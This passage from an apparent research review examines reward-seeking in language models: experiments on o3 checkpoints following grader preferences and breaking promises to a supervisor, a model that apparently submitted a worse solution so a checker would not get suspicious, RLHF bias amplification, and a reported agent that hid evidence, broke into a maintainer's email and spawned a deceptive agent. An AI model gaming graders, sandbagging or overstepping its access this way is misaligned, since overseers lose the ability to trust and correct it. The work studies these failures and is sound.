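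In the same study, Mistral-7B reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while still inflating its grades. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20, than for summaries, where it is harder to say what a correct answer is. Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

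### Models that follow the grader's preferences

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, comes closest of these experiments to measuring a goal. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour responded. To change the belief, they trained the model further on invented articles and papers that described the grader's preference as a fact. They did this rather than state the preference in the prompt because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test and do what they think the evaluator hopes to see.

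They made two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader rewards a feature f, such as a particular way of writing loops, while the developers prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, developers don't) − rate of f (developers want f, grader doesn't).

A single copy would be ambiguous because the articles might make the model use f more often just by mentioning it, or lead it to infer that users like f too. Giving the grader and the developers opposing preferences reduces both problems.

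Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool.

| Saved copy of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
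|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. As a check, the researchers measured a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, which had developed a weaker tendency to cheat.

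A habit can't easily explain these results, because the two late copies had the same training history apart from the invented articles. The late model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to an agent acting on the channel hypothesis. But the tests measured whether the model followed the grader's preferences and gave it no way to take over the grader, so they are not evidence of a motive to seize the channel. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the study, also notes that the measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another aim.

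The growth of the gap in o3 is harder to explain as Bayesian learning, because a Bayesian's odds would stay fixed as long as the grader rewarded what the developers intended. Højmark and colleagues suggest that working out what the grader rewards is a general strategy that scores well on many tasks, so training keeps reinforcing it. Flawed graders would have the same effect, since only pursuing approval is rewarded when approval and the intended behaviour differ. In that case, some of the feedback would be inaccurate. The experiment doesn't establish how much each explanation contributed, but repeating it with graders that made no mistakes would help to separate them.

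A model's written reasoning is a weaker guide. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two saved copies of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of cases but acted to please it in 39–42%, so they sometimes did this without reasoning about the grader. In one case where the reasoning was explicit, a user asked for an odd number, stray text described a grader that rewarded even ones, and a copy saved late in training answered 4.

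Of the examples Højmark and colleagues cite, the most direct attempt to manage an evaluator comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was plainly trying to control what a checker would believe, but we can't tell from one episode whether it did this to get reward, to complete the task or to avoid getting caught, or how often it would do the same elsewhere.

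In a comment under the 2025 post, Byrnes attributed o3's dishonesty to a minor training problem that companies would soon correct "without any new ideas". Companies may have fixed particular faults, but according to the study's summary, Anthropic still detected signs of attention to graders inside a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled. Such awareness is not misconduct in itself, since a model that has it can still do what its developers intend.

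### Shaping the preference data without a motive

A model can also influence its raters without aiming to. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, May 2026) starts from two features of reinforcement learning from human feedback: raters compare answers that the model itself wrote, and they record which answer is better but not why. If the model's good answers happen to share an irrelevant trait, raters who want quality will keep choosing that trait too.

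To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to have such a flaw. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't, with roughly equal probability. They then collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had another model, GPT-4.1, rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness. After they trained the Qwen model on these rankings, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19% to 100%.

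In 41% of the recorded comparisons, the preferred answer used the word "AI" and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse happened in only 0.12%. For human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. But the raters did not favor the word itself, since GPT-4.1 preferred the answer without it 79% of the time when comparing answers with similar content. The reward model learned to favor the word, giving the answer that contained it a higher score in 77% of similar pairs. Scores averaged 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. Under the standard formula for noisy choice, that gap implies about a 65% chance that a rater prefers the answer with the word.

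Selection alone can produce much of the effect. In a version without the trigger phrase, 45% of single answers mentioned AI. The share rose to 65% when the researchers took the higher-scoring of two answers, and to 97% when they took the highest-scoring of sixteen. The 65% is close to the maximum for two answers, which would be about 70% (1 − 0.546²) if an answer that mentioned AI always beat one that didn't. The model's weights don't change during selection, so the increase can't come from a newly learned motive.

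Here the model learned a wrong preference from honest feedback. This also shows that a learning process can be riggable in Armstrong's sense even if the model is unaware of its training. Hahm and colleagues created the flaw themselves and leave open whether it arises naturally. Marklund and colleagues give one reason to expect related errors, which is that people often confuse means with ends even when they write reward functions by hand.

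The mechanism also worked with other biases, including brand promotion, sexist claims and statements in favour of the model's own survival. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the word equally good, the bias did not grow. This suggests testing real systems by having raters compare answers of equal quality that differ only in the suspected feature. If raters prefer the answer without the feature but the reward model gives the other a higher score, the reward model has learned their preference incorrectly.

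Correcting the error after training began came with smaller gains in answer quality. Repeatedly collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model had largely stopped the bias from growing by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the share of biased answers to 59% and 67%. The resulting answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for a third design that let the bias reach 100%. A method for detecting the problem from clusters in the model's internal activity had a false positive rate of 56%.

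A Bayesian learner with a suitable likelihood would have an advantage here if its designers included the hypothesis that raters chose those answers for their quality. It could then request the matched comparisons, whereas the standard reward model only fits a score to the choices it is given.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

In his November 2026 Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, Paul Christiano said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue their own goals, and people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports the concern behind the warning, which is that training from human feedback rewards a model for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people. In Field's words, models "are learning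 to game this grading process". Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, also reports from the lectures that models can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for. This fits the behaviour that led Højmark and colleagues to change beliefs through training.

Christiano's main example in Field's report was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier in the year. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid evidence, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and argued for the change. This is deliberate manipulation of a person's judgement. But the maintainer was an obstacle to the task, not someone rating the agent, so the case doesn't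 show a motive to control feedback. An agent with a fixed goal and nothing left to learn could have the same reason to deceive the maintainer. One could test whether the score mattered by offering a similar agent a way to get full marks without completing the challenge.

According to Patel's interview summary, *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for known ways of cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

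These statements don't retract Christiano's 2016 argument. That argument was about a Bayesian agent whose model treats people's words as caused by preferences that were fixed before the agent first acted. The 2026 warning is about networks trained to score well, which have no such model built in.
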